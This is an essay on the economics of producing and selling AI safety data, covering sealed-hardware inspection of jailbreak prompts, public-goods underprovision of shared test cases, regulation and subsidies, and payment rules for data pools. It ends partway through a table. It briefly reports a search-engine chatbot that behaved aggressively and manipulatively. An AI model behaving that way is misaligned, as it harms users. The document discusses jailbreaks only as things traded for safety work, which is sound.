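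The limit is proportional to the assumed penalty. If getting caught cost each provider $100 million, the limit would be about $14 million, still far more than any bounty mentioned above. More seriously, the calculation covers only theft by the providers. An outsider who breaks in has no confidential-computing business to lose. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that researchers have already demonstrated, including some that infer secrets from a processor's memory timing or its pattern of memory use.

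Agents can also misjudge what the invention is worth. The buyer's budget limits overpayment, and the seller's agent rejects any offer below the agreed share. In the model's simplest case, errors are equally likely in both directions, so half of all deals fail, however small the errors are. This is partly because the seller's agent rejects even slightly low offers that would leave the seller better off than no deal.

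Suppose inventions are worth between $0 and $100,000, and sellers can again realise a fifth of the value alone. Without a budget cap, the buyer stops gaining on average once its agent's errors range up to $40,000 in either direction. A cap of $60,000 raises the tolerable error to $60,000. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the arrangement is robust even when agents are substantially flawed.

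That conclusion depends on who would gain from a deal. In Stephenson and colleagues' most extreme case, where errors can exceed the value of the best invention, the buyer's average gain is positive only if the seller's share is below 6/11. The seller's share is (1 + a)/2, where a is the fraction of the value the seller can realise alone, so a must be below 1/11. They also assume that errors do not grow with the complexity of the invention, which they acknowledge may be false.

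### Agents that forget

Schlegel and Sun study deliberate forgetting in general. They start with a game whose players remember everything they have seen, and give one player a pill that erases chosen memories. After taking it, the player can no longer tell apart some situations they could distinguish before. The other players see this happen, so a seller who expects the buyer to forget can risk showing the information.

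In their example, a spy offers a list of names to a foreign intelligence service. The service pays through an intermediary and checks the list. If it wants the names, the spy keeps the money; otherwise, its officers take the pill to forget the names and get the money back. The service can also insist that the spy take the pill, so that nobody else can buy the names later.

Software can evaluate information and then forget it more easily than people can. A developer can start a fresh copy of a language model, let it read the information, record its decision and delete the rest. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which prospective blood donors will tell an AI system their health history only if it deletes what it learns about those it rejects.

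The seller needs assurance that the deletion is real. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* had already proposed agents that forget, but Schlegel and Sun argue that this left a commitment problem, because a buyer could keep a hidden copy. They use sealed hardware to prevent this, and cite measurements showing that the protection slows Nvidia's Hopper chips by at most 7 per cent. The seller's half of the arrangement is harder to enforce, because a researcher who wrote a jailbreak cannot forget it or prove that no copy exists on a laptop at home.

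### Inspecting a jailbreak and an evaluation set

Suppose a jailbreak is worth $60,000 to a developer, and the researcher who found it values the credit from publishing it at $20,000. The researcher loads the prompt into the sealed hardware. The developer loads a copy of its model, a set of test questions, a list of known attacks and a budget. The developer's agent runs the prompt to check that it works, then compares it with the list. If the prompt is new, Stephenson and colleagues' formula gives a price of $40,000. If the developer already knows the prompt, the agent declines and the hardware deletes it. The developer sees the prompt only if it buys it, and the list stays hidden from the researcher.

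A researcher who searched for a jailbreak on the developer's public service may already have revealed the prompt to the developer. Sealed inspection therefore works better when the researcher finds the jailbreak on an openly available model or searches entirely inside the sealed environment.

Another difficulty is that the model has to be inside the hardware with the prompt, and the model may well be worth more than $1 billion. A developer could reasonably refuse to risk it for a $40,000 purchase, although Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation puts a Gemini model in a similar environment. Keeping the model outside would protect it, but the prompt would then have to leave the hardware.

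An evaluation set is easier to inspect. The buyer's agent can read every item, check the labels and count near-duplicates. By comparing the set with the buyer's records, it can also find rare items that a random sample would miss, such as 20 new jailbreaks in a collection of 10,000. The buyer sees none of the items before paying.

If the sale goes through, however, the buyer can train a model on the items, so the owner may prefer to sell only scores. Schlegel and Sun describe one-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets. With such a program, a developer could pay to score one version of a model but could not rerun the test on adjusted versions. The hardware would delete the items whatever the score.

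### After the first sale

Sealed inspection helps the first buyer decide whether to pay, but its protection ends when that buyer receives the data. Arrow's copying problem remains, because the first buyer can pass on copies and a second buyer then has no reason to go to the original seller. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) responds to this problem by proposing that producers bargain as a group over how AI companies may use their information.

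Better inspection also does not help people outside the deal. Suppose the jailbreak worth $60,000 to one developer is worth $30,000 to each of four others whose models have the same weakness, and that fixing all five models would prevent $200,000 of fraud. The total benefit is $380,000, so the jailbreak is worth finding if doing so costs $250,000. But the first developer will pay no more than $60,000, and a non-disclosure agreement like OpenAI's would stop the researcher from approaching the others. Even if the researcher could sell to all five at the full value to each, the sales would bring in only $180,000. Better inspection would not raise that figure, because each developer already knows what the jailbreak is worth to it, and the people who would have lost money to fraud are not buyers.

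## When too little is produced

Some jailbreaks are worth finding, but nobody looks for them because the finder can collect only part of their value. The same problem reduces how many test cases people write, how many failures they document and how many training examples they label. Measuring the shortfall requires a standard for how much should be produced.

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard rule for public goods in 1954. Production should continue as long as the next unit is worth more to all its users together than it costs. At the right amount X,

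MB₁(X) + MB₂(X) + … + MBₙ(X) = MC(X)

where MBᵢ is the marginal benefit to user i, meaning the value of one more unit to that user, and MC is the cost of that unit. For a private good such as bread, each buyer's own marginal benefit should equal the cost, because only one person can eat a given slice. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, notes that Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen had both recognised this condition before Samuelson.

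More than one amount can satisfy the condition. In one of Bergstrom's examples, two people share a public good, and each would pay more for it if they had more income. One of them cares about it more than the other, so the right amount depends on how income is divided between them. If willingness to pay did not depend on wealth, only one amount would satisfy the condition. Bergstrom considers this assumption unrealistic for households, because rich and poor communities choose different public services. It fits companies better, since they can value data by the profit it brings.

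### Five developers and one test collection

Suppose five developers use the same collection of safety test cases. If the collection has X thousand cases, each developer gains 10√X million dollars, mostly from fewer accidents. Every thousand cases costs $1 million to write and check, and all five developers can use any case that one of them pays for. The square root represents diminishing returns, so the first thousand cases are worth $10 million to each developer and the hundredth thousand only about $0.5 million.

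A developer acting in its own interest buys until its marginal benefit falls to the cost of 1. Its gain is 10√X, so its marginal benefit is 5/√X, which equals 1 at X = 25. The five developers together gain 50√X, so their summed marginal benefit is 25/√X. Samuelson's condition sets this sum equal to the cost, which gives X = 625.

| $ million | 25 thousand cases | 625 thousand cases |
|---|---|---|
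| Gain to each developer | 50 | 250 |
| Gain to all five | 250 | 1,250 |
| Cost | 25 | 625 |
| Gain to all five minus cost | 225 | 625 |

Voluntary provision therefore leaves the developers $400 million worse off than they could be. After the first 25,000 cases, the next thousand would cost $1 million and be worth about $0.99 million to each developer, or $4.95 million to all five together. No developer buys them, because the buyer would lose about $10,000.

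The optimum is 25 times the voluntary amount because the gain follows a square root, which makes the ratio the square of the number of equal users, here five. In Bergstrom's two-person example of the same form, one person choosing alone provides a quarter of a unit and the joint optimum is one unit. The gap would be smaller if the benefits of extra data fell off faster. If gains were proportional to the logarithm of X, for example, the optimum for five developers would be only five times what one would buy. The finding that developers buy too little is therefore more reliable than the factor of 25.

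The model does not determine who pays for the 25 thousand cases. If each developer pays $5 million, none of them wants to change its contribution. The same is true if one pays the whole $25 million, because it would buy 25 thousand cases even if it were alone, and the others have no reason to add to them. A developer's net gain is $45 million if it pays a fifth, $25 million if it pays everything, and $50 million if it pays nothing. Each therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, so the collection may be late as well as too small.

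These figures count only the benefits to developers. If the same test cases also prevent fraud that would have cost the public 10√X million dollars, Samuelson's sum has a sixth term and the right amount rises to 900 thousand. Voluntary purchases stay at 25 thousand because the people who would have lost the money are not contributing.

### When one developer has more at stake

A small difference in developers' gains is enough to determine who pays. If one developer gains 11√X and the other four each gain 10√X, the first buys 30.25 thousand cases. The others would want only 25 thousand in total, so they buy none.

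The loss can nearly disappear when one developer gains much more from the data than the others. Suppose the five developers' total gain is still 50√X, but one large developer gets 42√X of it and four small ones get 2√X each. The large developer buys 441 thousand cases for its own use. The joint optimum is still 625 thousand, but the group's net gain is $609 million, only $16 million below the maximum. Each small developer gets $42 million worth of data without paying, which may seem unfair but does little to reduce the group's net gain.

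The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group in which some members have enough at stake to provide a public good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states may be in this position with AI safety and could fund it out of self-interest. They add that acting alone might also intensify a race between states, which would offset some of the benefit.

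Economists have found a similar pattern in models where willingness to give rises with income. According to Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, James Andreoni showed in 1988 that with many potential contributors, only the richest contributes. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, point out that making incomes more equal can reduce how much of a public good people provide. An AI industry with several equal competitors may have other advantages, but in the five-developer example it funds 25 thousand shared test cases, compared with 441 thousand in an industry with one dominant developer.

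### Sums, best shots and weakest links

The example assumes that contributions add up. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) observed that economists had traditionally assumed this about public goods, and he described two alternatives. Under a best-shot rule, everyone gets the benefit of the largest single contribution, while under a weakest-link rule they get only the benefit of the smallest.

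The shared supply of incident reports is roughly the sum of what each company contributes. If one company documents 50 failures and another documents 30 different ones, a public database can hold 80, and a reader can learn from all of them. The database would cover fewer than 80 failures if the two companies reported some of the same ones.

Competing tests for the same hazard are closer to a best shot. Suppose several groups each write a test of whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice, and the industry adopts the best one. The other tests contribute almost nothing. If the five developers each spent $5 million on a separate test, they would get five tests of 5,000 cases each and use only one. To get a test of 25,000 cases, one developer has to pay all $25 million, and each would prefer that another developer pay.

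Safety training can have a weakest link. Someone who wants help writing fraudulent emails can try every chatbot and use the one that refuses least often, so the public's protection depends on the developer with the poorest training data. Suppose each of the five developers has its own training set and gains 10√X million dollars, where X is now the size of the smallest set in thousands of examples. If all five have 25 thousand examples, which is the best outcome for the group, a developer that cuts its set to 16 thousand saves $9 million but loses $10 million, so free-riding loses money. But if the other four have only 4 thousand each, the fifth gains nothing by having more. The developers then need to agree on a common minimum, which each will want to meet if the others do.

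A developer with little at stake can still hold the others back. This problem is easier to address with data than with most weakest-link goods, because better-supplied developers can give the weakest one a copy of their training examples at almost no cost, though they cannot make that developer use the examples.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, argued that free-riding should be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Their experiments strongly confirmed this when participants chose in turn. The study was partly an attempt to explain why people free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. The figure of 25 thousand may therefore be too pessimistic, although the participants did not have to justify their contributions to shareholders, as a company might.

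AI Impacts (2016) was more hopeful about best-shot goods. It used economist Scott Barrett's classification to analyse a future in which governments build superintelligent AI, and compared the technical problem of making such AI safe to deflecting an asteroid. A single country can do the work, and at least one will probably find it worthwhile if they are not racing each other. This is compatible with Harrison and Hirshleifer's result, because a country facing an asteroid has enough at stake to fund the whole effort itself, while users who each have only a modest interest in a best-shot good can easily all leave it to someone else.

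### When outside money replaces private money

If a foundation gives the five equal developers 10 thousand free test cases, they buy 15 thousand instead of the 25 thousand they had planned. The foundation has spent $10 million, the developers have saved $10 million, and the collection still has 25 thousand cases. A gift of 25 thousand cases would end private purchases without enlarging the collection.

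A larger gift does add data. To reach the optimum, the foundation would have to pay for all 625 thousand cases. Of these, 600 thousand would be additional, so only 4 per cent of its money would replace private spending. Displacement is therefore most serious when grants are small or when developers would have bought nearly the right amount anyway.

The best-known result of this kind is in *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986), which generalised an earlier theorem by Peter Warr. Suppose a government takes $1 million from one contributor to a public good and gives it to another. In the model, the first then contributes $1 million less and the second $1 million more, so the total stays the same even if the second is more generous. Similarly, if a government taxes the contributors and spends the money on the same public good, they reduce their own contributions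 by the amount of the tax.

Faias and colleagues stress that this result holds only if the money moves between people who already contribute and nobody loses so much that they stop contributing. For example, a $3 million tax on a developer that contributes $5 million can displace $3 million of its contribution, but a $7 million tax can displace only $5 million. A tax on companies that contribute nothing does not reduce their contributions, though others may contribute less in response to what the government buys.

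Outside funding often displaces only part of what contributors would have given. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* considers a single contributor who values private spending and the public good separately. A dollar from outside reduces that person's contribution by w″/(v″ + w″) dollars, where v″ and w″ are the rates at which the marginal values of private spending and the public good fall. If the two rates are equal, the contributor gives 50 cents less and the total rises by 50 cents. In the five-developer example, a dollar of profit is always worth a dollar, so v″ is zero and displacement is complete.

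All of this assumes that the outside money buys something the contributors would otherwise have bought. If no developer would have paid for test cases in Khmer, a foundation that pays for them doesn't displace any developer's spending. A funder can also pay part of the cost of whatever developers choose to buy. *Do Government Subsidies Increase the Private Supply of Public Goods?* (Bergstrom and Andreoni, 1996) shows, in a model, that raising the rate of such a subsidy always increases the total supply of the public good, provided people want more of both public and private goods as they get richer.

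### The case for a public trust

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, apply the free-riding argument to AI. They propose a national data trust that would collect training data from the internet and from paid annotators, and license it to commercial developers in return for a share of revenue. "Safety-enhancing" data, such as human judgements about which answers are harmless, would be exempt from these conditions. The trust would consult experts and affected communities about which data to produce, pay for the work or find partners to do it, and publish the results.

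Chan and colleagues, like Blomquist and colleagues, regard safety as a public good, and they infer that developers have an incentive to free-ride on the development of safety-enhancing data. Developers can also gain market share by cutting corners. Chan and colleagues mention Microsoft, the first large company to put a chatbot in its search engine, where it behaved aggressively and manipulatively. Publishing the data would save developers a large expense and let outsiders check it for mistakes.

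This argument combines two problems. A developer might free-ride by using other developers' published data instead of producing its own, as in the five-developer example. It might also neglect safety because the harm falls on people who are not its customers, and it could do this even if every developer kept its data secret. A public trust would solve the free-riding problem, since nobody would have to wait for a competitor to pay for the data. It would do less about neglect, because a developer with little reason to make its model safer might not bother to spend time and computing power training on the data, even if it didn't have to pay to produce them.

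### Data bought along a supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models safety investment in more detail, measuring it by the number of data points that companies collect for safety training. In the paper, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use the model as a customer-service chatbot, which might give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, for example through damage to their reputations. The provider does not, but it can charge more for a safer model.

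The provider first decides how many data points to collect, n. It then bargains with each client over a fee. Each client adds k data points of its own, and finally the clients compete for customers. A client's data help only that client, whereas the provider's data help them all but suit each one's needs less well. The effective amount of safety data for a client is approximately k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the provider's data points are worth 100 of a client's own. A client's cost per unit sold is

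a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost due to imperfect training, and β measures how quickly more data reduce it.

Each client has a target for its effective amount of data, and collects whatever the provider's data do not supply. Suppose the target is 300. If the provider collects 10,000 data points, which count as 100 for each client, each client collects another 200. If the provider collects 40,000, which count as 200, each client collects another 100. The provider's data displace the clients' data, as the foundation's gift did. Accidents become less common only if the provider collects more than 90,000.

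The provider may still collect too little. Suppose it has five clients. Each data point costs the provider $1 or a client $80 to produce, and bargaining over a subscription fee gives the provider half of any gain. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 data points would cost the provider $30,000. Each client would then need 100 fewer of its own, which would save the five of them $40,000. The industry would gain $10,000, but the provider's half of the saving is only $20,000, so it stops at 10,000. The clients would be willing to pay it to continue, but each negotiates separately, and no single contract covers the benefit to them all.

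In this example, the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive without making the chatbots less safe, because the clients make up the difference. Underinvestment reduces safety only when the provider's data exceed the clients' targets, so the clients add nothing.

The clients often collect more data than would maximise the industry's profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, which is a gain to the agency but not to the industry. If there are five clients whose products are moderately close substitutes (γ = 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each client's target is about 53 per cent above the most profitable level for the industry. But when Tsoy adds consumers' gains from buying the product, the same target is about 3 per cent too low. With closer substitutes (γ = 0.8), it is about 9 per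 cent too high. Additional competitors also have an opposing effect, because they reduce each client's profits and therefore the amount it wants to spend on safety.

Neither benchmark includes the harm that accidents do to consumers beyond what the clients pay for. Tsoy considers this harm in an extension and finds that it can raise or lower the best level of investment. More data make each use of the chatbot safer but also lower the clients' costs, which leads to more sales and more uses in which something can go wrong.

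### Regulation and subsidy in Tsoy's model

A minimum safety standard for the clients' products has no effect if it is below the safety level they already aim for. A higher standard forces them to collect more data, and the provider does not collect less in response. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found in an earlier model that weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy says the results differ partly because the earlier model left out competition between clients and the details of bargaining.

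A regulator can also require the provider to collect a minimum amount of data. In the example, a minimum of 40,000 data points would leave the accident rate unchanged but save the industry $10,000. A minimum above 90,000 would make the chatbots safer. But if either kind of standard is too strict, the clients may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Larger fines for accidents also increase investment in safety and reduce profits. Moving existing liability from the clients to the provider changes only the fee, which rises to cover it.

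Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, but their effect depends on who receives them. While the clients are still adding their own data, subsidizing them increases the total amount of data, whereas a small subsidy to the provider mostly saves the clients money. Once the provider supplies all the data, subsidizing the provider makes the model safer. Somebody has to fund these subsidies, and Tsoy suggests that a regulator could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

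The model excludes catastrophic risk. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows, and assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. The model's relatively encouraging results about client firms therefore do not apply to cases such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon. A travel agency can pay for most of the damage its bad advice causes, but a catastrophe could cost far more than the responsible company is worth.

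### Do customers make free-riding unprofitable?

Chan and colleagues suggest that developers who spend more time on safety data are less competitive, while in Tsoy's model safety data help a client win business. The two accounts differ mainly on how customers and the public respond to accidents. Chan and colleagues think people may well keep using a product that has enabled misuse because it is useful, but they acknowledge that their claim depends on this response and call for more research.

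Customer demand for safety does not remove the shortfall in shared data. In the five-developer example, each developer's gain of 10√X can already include the sales it would lose if its chatbot had more accidents. If customers cared twice as much and the gain doubled to 20√X, a developer acting alone would buy 100 thousand test cases instead of 25 thousand, which would make everyone safer. But the joint optimum would rise to 2.5 million, still 25 times what a developer would buy alone, and the incentive to let someone else pay would be just as strong.

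Customer demand gives developers more reason to produce safety data they can keep private than data they would share. If customers prefer the safest chatbot, a developer can gain sales by training on data its competitors lack, and may spend more on it than would be best for the industry as a whole. Sharing the data would reduce that advantage. The claim that developers produce too little safety data is therefore more plausible for shared data than for safety data overall.

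Whether too little data is produced also depends on who suffers the harm. A traveller who gets bad advice about a cancellation can complain, demand compensation or use another agency next time. A pensioner who loses money to a fraudster's chatbot-written email probably does not know which company made the chatbot. That company's customer is the fraudster, who would prefer a chatbot with less safety training. Unless the threat of fines, lawsuits or bad publicity is strong enough, developers have little commercial reason to pay for data that would prevent such harm, even if they can keep the data private.

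## What free copying changes

The five-developer example assumed that every developer could use any test case that another had paid for. If each developer instead keeps its cases to itself, it makes the 25 thousand it would make alone. Together the five spend $125 million on 125 thousand cases, but each can use only its own. Each gains $50 million before costs, so the joint net gain is $125 million.

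The effect of free copying on this outcome depends on whether the developers expect it. Suppose the cases already exist, no two are alike, and a new law unexpectedly makes every developer publish them. Each developer now has 125 thousand cases and gains about $112 million from them. The cost has not changed, so the joint net gain rises to about $434 million. Arrow regarded the difficulty of charging for existing information like this as an advantage.

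If the developers know from the start that everything will be pooled, they make only 25,000 cases between them, as in the original example.

| | Cases made (thousands) | Cases each can use (thousands) | Joint net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 125 | 25 | 125 |
| Pooled by surprise | 125 | 125 | 434 |
| Pooling expected | 25 | 25 | 225 |
| Joint optimum | 625 | 625 | 625 |

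When developers expect to pool their data, they produce four-fifths less of it but end up $100 million better off than if they worked alone. Each has as many cases to use as before, and the group no longer pays for five separate collections. Judging a sharing policy by the number of contributions would miss this gain. But the pool is still only 4 per cent of the optimal size.

The gain from surprise pooling is hard to repeat. If test cases go out of date every year, a law of this kind produces $434 million in the first year and $225 million in each later year, because developers by then expect it. The first-year figure assumes that the five collections do not overlap. If they together contain only 49,000 different cases, surprise pooling gains no more than expected pooling.

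Pooling can still make products less safe if developers collect data partly to win customers from each other. Suppose half of each developer's gain of 10√X million dollars comes from being safer than its rivals. When all five share their data, that half disappears, and they produce only 6,250 cases in total. The developers are better off, because their efforts to outdo each other had cancelled out. But each chatbot benefits from only a quarter as many cases as before, and the public bears some of the loss.

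### Does the producer's return fall to zero?

The developers in the five-developer example make data for their own use, but a producer who sells data has to worry about Arrow's copying problem. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to worsen this problem by making it easier to extract value from whatever is public.

In *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, Boldrin and Levine (2002) dispute the conclusion that producers earn nothing. In their model, an innovator with no patent or copyright sells the first copy to a buyer who can immediately start making and selling more. But copying takes time, and people can make only so many copies in each period. The first copy therefore commands a price, both because no others exist yet and because its buyer is also paying for the chance to make and sell more. The innovator goes ahead if that price covers the cost of creating the first copy.

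Suppose a safety training set is worth $1 million a month to each of five developers and stays useful for a year. If the number of copies doubles every month, there are one, two and four copies in the first three months. That is fewer than the five developers want, so each copy rents for $1 million a month. In the fourth month there are eight copies, and the price falls to zero. Ignoring interest, the first copy is worth $1 million + $2 million + $4 million = $7 million. The developers get $52 million of use from the data over the year, so the producer captures about 13 per cent.

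Faster copying increases the benefit from the data but reduces the producer's income. If the copies multiply tenfold each month, the developers get $56 million of use and the first copy sells for $1 million. If they double every day, the developers get almost $60 million of use and the first copy sells for about $230,000. A set that costs $3 million to make would be worth making in all three cases, but a producer relying on sales would make it only in the first.

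Boldrin and Levine point out that faster copying can also raise the producer's income. The price of each copy falls, but if demand is elastic, sales rise more than enough to make up for it. *Was Napster Right?* (Clement 2002) collected other economists' responses. Benjamin Klein objected that if demand for music were this elastic, record companies would already be pricing CDs as low as possible. In a later version of the paper, Boldrin and Levine (2005) replied that making copies is neither free nor unlimited, so one cannot infer the elasticity of demand from the companies' prices.

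The argument does not help much with safety data sold to developers, whatever the answer for music. If there are only five developers and each needs one copy, a sixth is worthless. Boldrin and Levine themselves note that demand must be inelastic near the point where the price reaches zero.

A stronger objection concerns speed. Robert Solow, another respondent, suggested looking at what happens as the interval between invention and copying shrinks. Quah (2002), in *24/7 competitive innovation*, found that if people can act ever faster as technology advances, the traditional view that competitive markets fail is right. But competitive markets became efficient when the model let both consumers and owners make and sell copies, and also when it distinguished non-rivalry from infinite reproduction. The 2005 version accepts that if copying takes less and less time, the value of having the only copy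 effectively falls to zero.

Paul Romer thought the right to sell the first copy "would truly be an empty promise" for a drug company, since a competitor could buy one pill and start making its own. Robert Lucas considered the theory internally correct and said the issue was where it applies. He found it convincing for music but doubted that anyone would spend millions on a new drug that others could quickly copy.

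Boldrin and Levine also concede that some worthwhile innovations will not happen, because half an invention is rarely useful and selling the first copy may not cover the cost of developing the whole invention. Datasets partly avoid this problem. A novel with half its chapters missing is nearly worthless, but in the five-developer example, half the test cases provide about 71 per cent of the benefit. A producer who can't recover the cost of 20,000 cases might still make 5,000. Low revenue is therefore more likely to result in a small safety dataset than in none.

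### How much lead time does a dataset have?

Boldrin and Levine's historical evidence comes mostly from slower forms of copying. In the nineteenth century, English books had no copyright in the United States, yet American publishers paid English authors for early copies so they could sell the books before rivals reprinted them. Some authors earned more this way than from royalties at home. Readers also benefited from lower prices. *A Christmas Carol* cost six cents in America and about $2.50 in England.

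The 2005 version adds a more recent case. The official report on the September 11 attacks was free to download on the day it came out, and anyone could reprint it, but W. W. Norton agreed to publish it in paperback. This is good evidence that a publisher can expect to recover the cost of printing a free document. It is weaker evidence that a publisher can recover the first-copy cost, because the government had paid for the investigation and Norton paid nothing for the publishing rights.

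Anyone can download a safety dataset in seconds or minutes, but using it may take longer. A developer that receives a training set just after finishing a model may have to wait months for the next training run. Filters are quicker to update, so a published jailbreak gives its finder hardly any lead over others. Data holders can also create a lead by delaying release. The AI Incident Database, for example, offers sponsors early access to records that later become free.

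A delay before sharing can help the group as well as the producer, because developers who have to wait for each other's data make more of their own. Suppose test cases stay equally useful for a year, and each developer keeps its new cases private for part of that year before everyone can copy them.

| Months private | Cases made by all five (thousands) | Joint net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
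| 0 | 25 | 225 |
| 3 | 43 | 239 |
| 6 | 65 | 227 |
| 12 | 125 | 125 |

The best delay in this example is about three months. It raises production by about 70 per cent but the net gain by only 6 per cent, because some of the extra spending goes on separate collections that nobody else can use at first. No length of delay brings the developers close to the optimum of $625 million.

Producers can also give the data away and sell a related product or service. In 2002, the software company Red Hat charged $59.95 for a version of the Linux operating system that two competitors legally copied and sold for about $16. Red Hat sold many more copies than they did, which Boldrin and Levine attribute to its expertise. It later gave the basic system away and charged $349 to $2,499 a year for a supported version. A firm that tests chatbots could similarly publish its attack prompts to advertise its services.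 This works better for data that demonstrate a skill than for, say, 100,000 routine preference labels, from which customers could learn little about whom to hire.

### Paying contributors by what they add

A data pool could also pay its contributors from a common fund, according to how much their data improve the result. The usual formula is the Shapley value, from game theory. A contributor's Shapley value is the improvement its data make when added to the data already in the pool, averaged over all possible orders in which contributors could join one at a time. If two contributors offer identical data worth 1, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets one half.

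Free copying breaks this formula. If one seller submits a second copy under another name, there are three apparent contributors, each equally likely to arrive first, and each gets a third. The seller with two names collects two-thirds without adding anything. With nine names, that seller would collect 90 per cent.

The duplicate-seller example comes from Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*. They proposed a replication-robust rule, meaning one under which copying does not pay. It reduces the payment for data that resemble other data on sale. The rule multiplies each Shapley value by

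exp(−λS)

where S is the sum of the item's similarities to all the others, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is the natural logarithm of 2, every identical item halves the payment. Two honest sellers with the same data then get ½ × ½ = ¼ each. A seller who submits a second copy gets ⅓ × ¼ = 1/12 for each name, or 1/6 in total, and so does better to submit the data once.

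That value of λ gives the mildest penalty of this form that reliably removes the incentive to copy, but it is still expensive for honest sellers. In the example, half the money goes unpaid even though nobody has cheated. Suppose five people independently write jailbreaks that contribute equally, and the similarity between each pair is 0.5. Each receives only a quarter of their Shapley value. The penalty encourages people to look for something unusual, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, but it also falls on researchers who can't know in advance that their finds will resemble someone else's.

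Agarwal and colleagues proved that some such loss is unavoidable when sellers are anonymous. Three identical files look the same whether they came from three people or from two, one of whom used two names. If the market treats the files equally and pays out their full value, each name receives a third, so a person using two names receives two-thirds.

The penalty also lets sellers hurt each other. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, object that a spiteful seller can still give up some of its own income to reduce a rival's. In the example with two sellers, the one who makes a second copy loses 1/12, but the other loses 1/6. A labelling firm might well accept that loss to hurt a firm competing for the same contracts.

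Falconer and colleagues change how the market measures a contribution. Earlier methods estimated missing data from whatever was still available, so a copy could stand in for the original and earn credit for it. Their method measures how predictions would change if someone set one input independently of the others. They prove that this makes payments robust to copying, including by spiteful sellers. But they developed the method for regression models that are linear in their coefficients and tested it on wind-power forecasts, where each seller supplies a series of numbers. It therefore does not apply directly to a collection of attack prompts.

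In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved that the Shapley value is not robust to copying when data has diminishing returns. They compared it with the Banzhaf value, which averages the improvement a contributor makes to every possible group of other contributors, weighting each group equally. In the duplicate-seller example, the seller with two names gets a quarter for each under the Banzhaf value, the same total as before, but the honest seller's payment falls from a half to a quarter. A seller can therefore use copying to reduce a competitor's payment at no cost to itself.

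Another option is to limit who can take part. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2019) designed a market in which no participant receives anyone else's data, which also prevents resale. According to Falconer and colleagues, each seller in this market must have its own prediction task. They consider this a practical obstacle, but the requirement would suit a group of AI developers, who all have models to improve.

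Paraphrases are a harder problem than exact copies, because a language model can produce a thousand of them in minutes. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes grouping similar items and calculating payments for the groups instead of for the names that submitted them. In a simulated market with eight providers, a provider that spread duplicates or near-duplicates over several names could raise its Shapley payment to 1.74 times the honest amount. Paying by groups reduced this to 0.96 times, so the provider earned less than it would have by submitting honestly.

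Even with grouping, providers who split their data between three names without copying any still received about 1.6 times the honest amount. Grouping can even make cheating more profitable if it's done badly. When the system often linked unrelated providers' data by mistake and gave each name an equal share of the group's payment, a cheat could collect 2.46 times the honest amount. The right threshold for calling two items similar also differed between image and text data, so a pool of jailbreaks would need its own threshold.

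Knowing who produced what first would help. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes a version of the Shapley value that takes the order of production into account. An exact copy adds nothing to the original, while a variation can earn a payment for the new information it adds. A jailbreak pool could use this method to pay both the person who found an attack and the person who adapted it to Khmer. But somebody has to record the order in a way that contributors cannot falsify.

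None of these rules determines how much a contributor needs to be paid. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) finds that neither the Shapley value nor a simpler measure, the loss from leaving one contributor out, gives sellers with private information a reason to report it truthfully. If a labelling firm expected its reported costs to affect its payment, it could gain by exaggerating them.

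For safety data, checking identities may be more useful than a cleverer formula. OpenAI already vets entrants to its biosafety bounty, and five large developers could hardly join a pool under false names. False names are a more serious problem for pools that anyone can join, which are also the most likely to attract a hobbyist with an unusual attack.

### When models write the data

The price of the first copy only has to cover the cost of making the original, and the technology that speeds up copying may also lower that cost. Boldrin and Levine cite an estimate that the cost of a sound studio fell from $50,000 to $1,000 between 1992 and 2002. In the training-set example, daily doubling reduced the first copy's price to about $230,000. That would cover a set that a language model helped to make for $200,000, but not one that cost $3 million to make.

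Models already do some of this work, including part of the attack writing for LLM360 K2. The cost of checking has not fallen as fast. Suppose a model writes candidate test cases for a cent each, a person charges $30 to check one, and one in ten is good enough to keep, which is roughly the rate in the GSMA's contest. Each usable case then costs about $300, almost all of it for checking.

Cheaper production alone does not bring developers closer to the joint optimum. If the cost of a case in the five-developer example falls from $1,000 to $100, a developer acting alone buys 2.5 million cases instead of 25 thousand, but the joint optimum rises from 625 thousand to 62.5 million, still 25 times what the lone developer buys.

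These figures ignore the cost of using the cases. Copying a case is nearly free, but each developer has to pay for the computing to run it. Suppose this costs each developer $100 per case, as it might for a long test of an AI agent.

| Cost of writing and checking a case | Cases bought voluntarily (thousands) | Joint optimum (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
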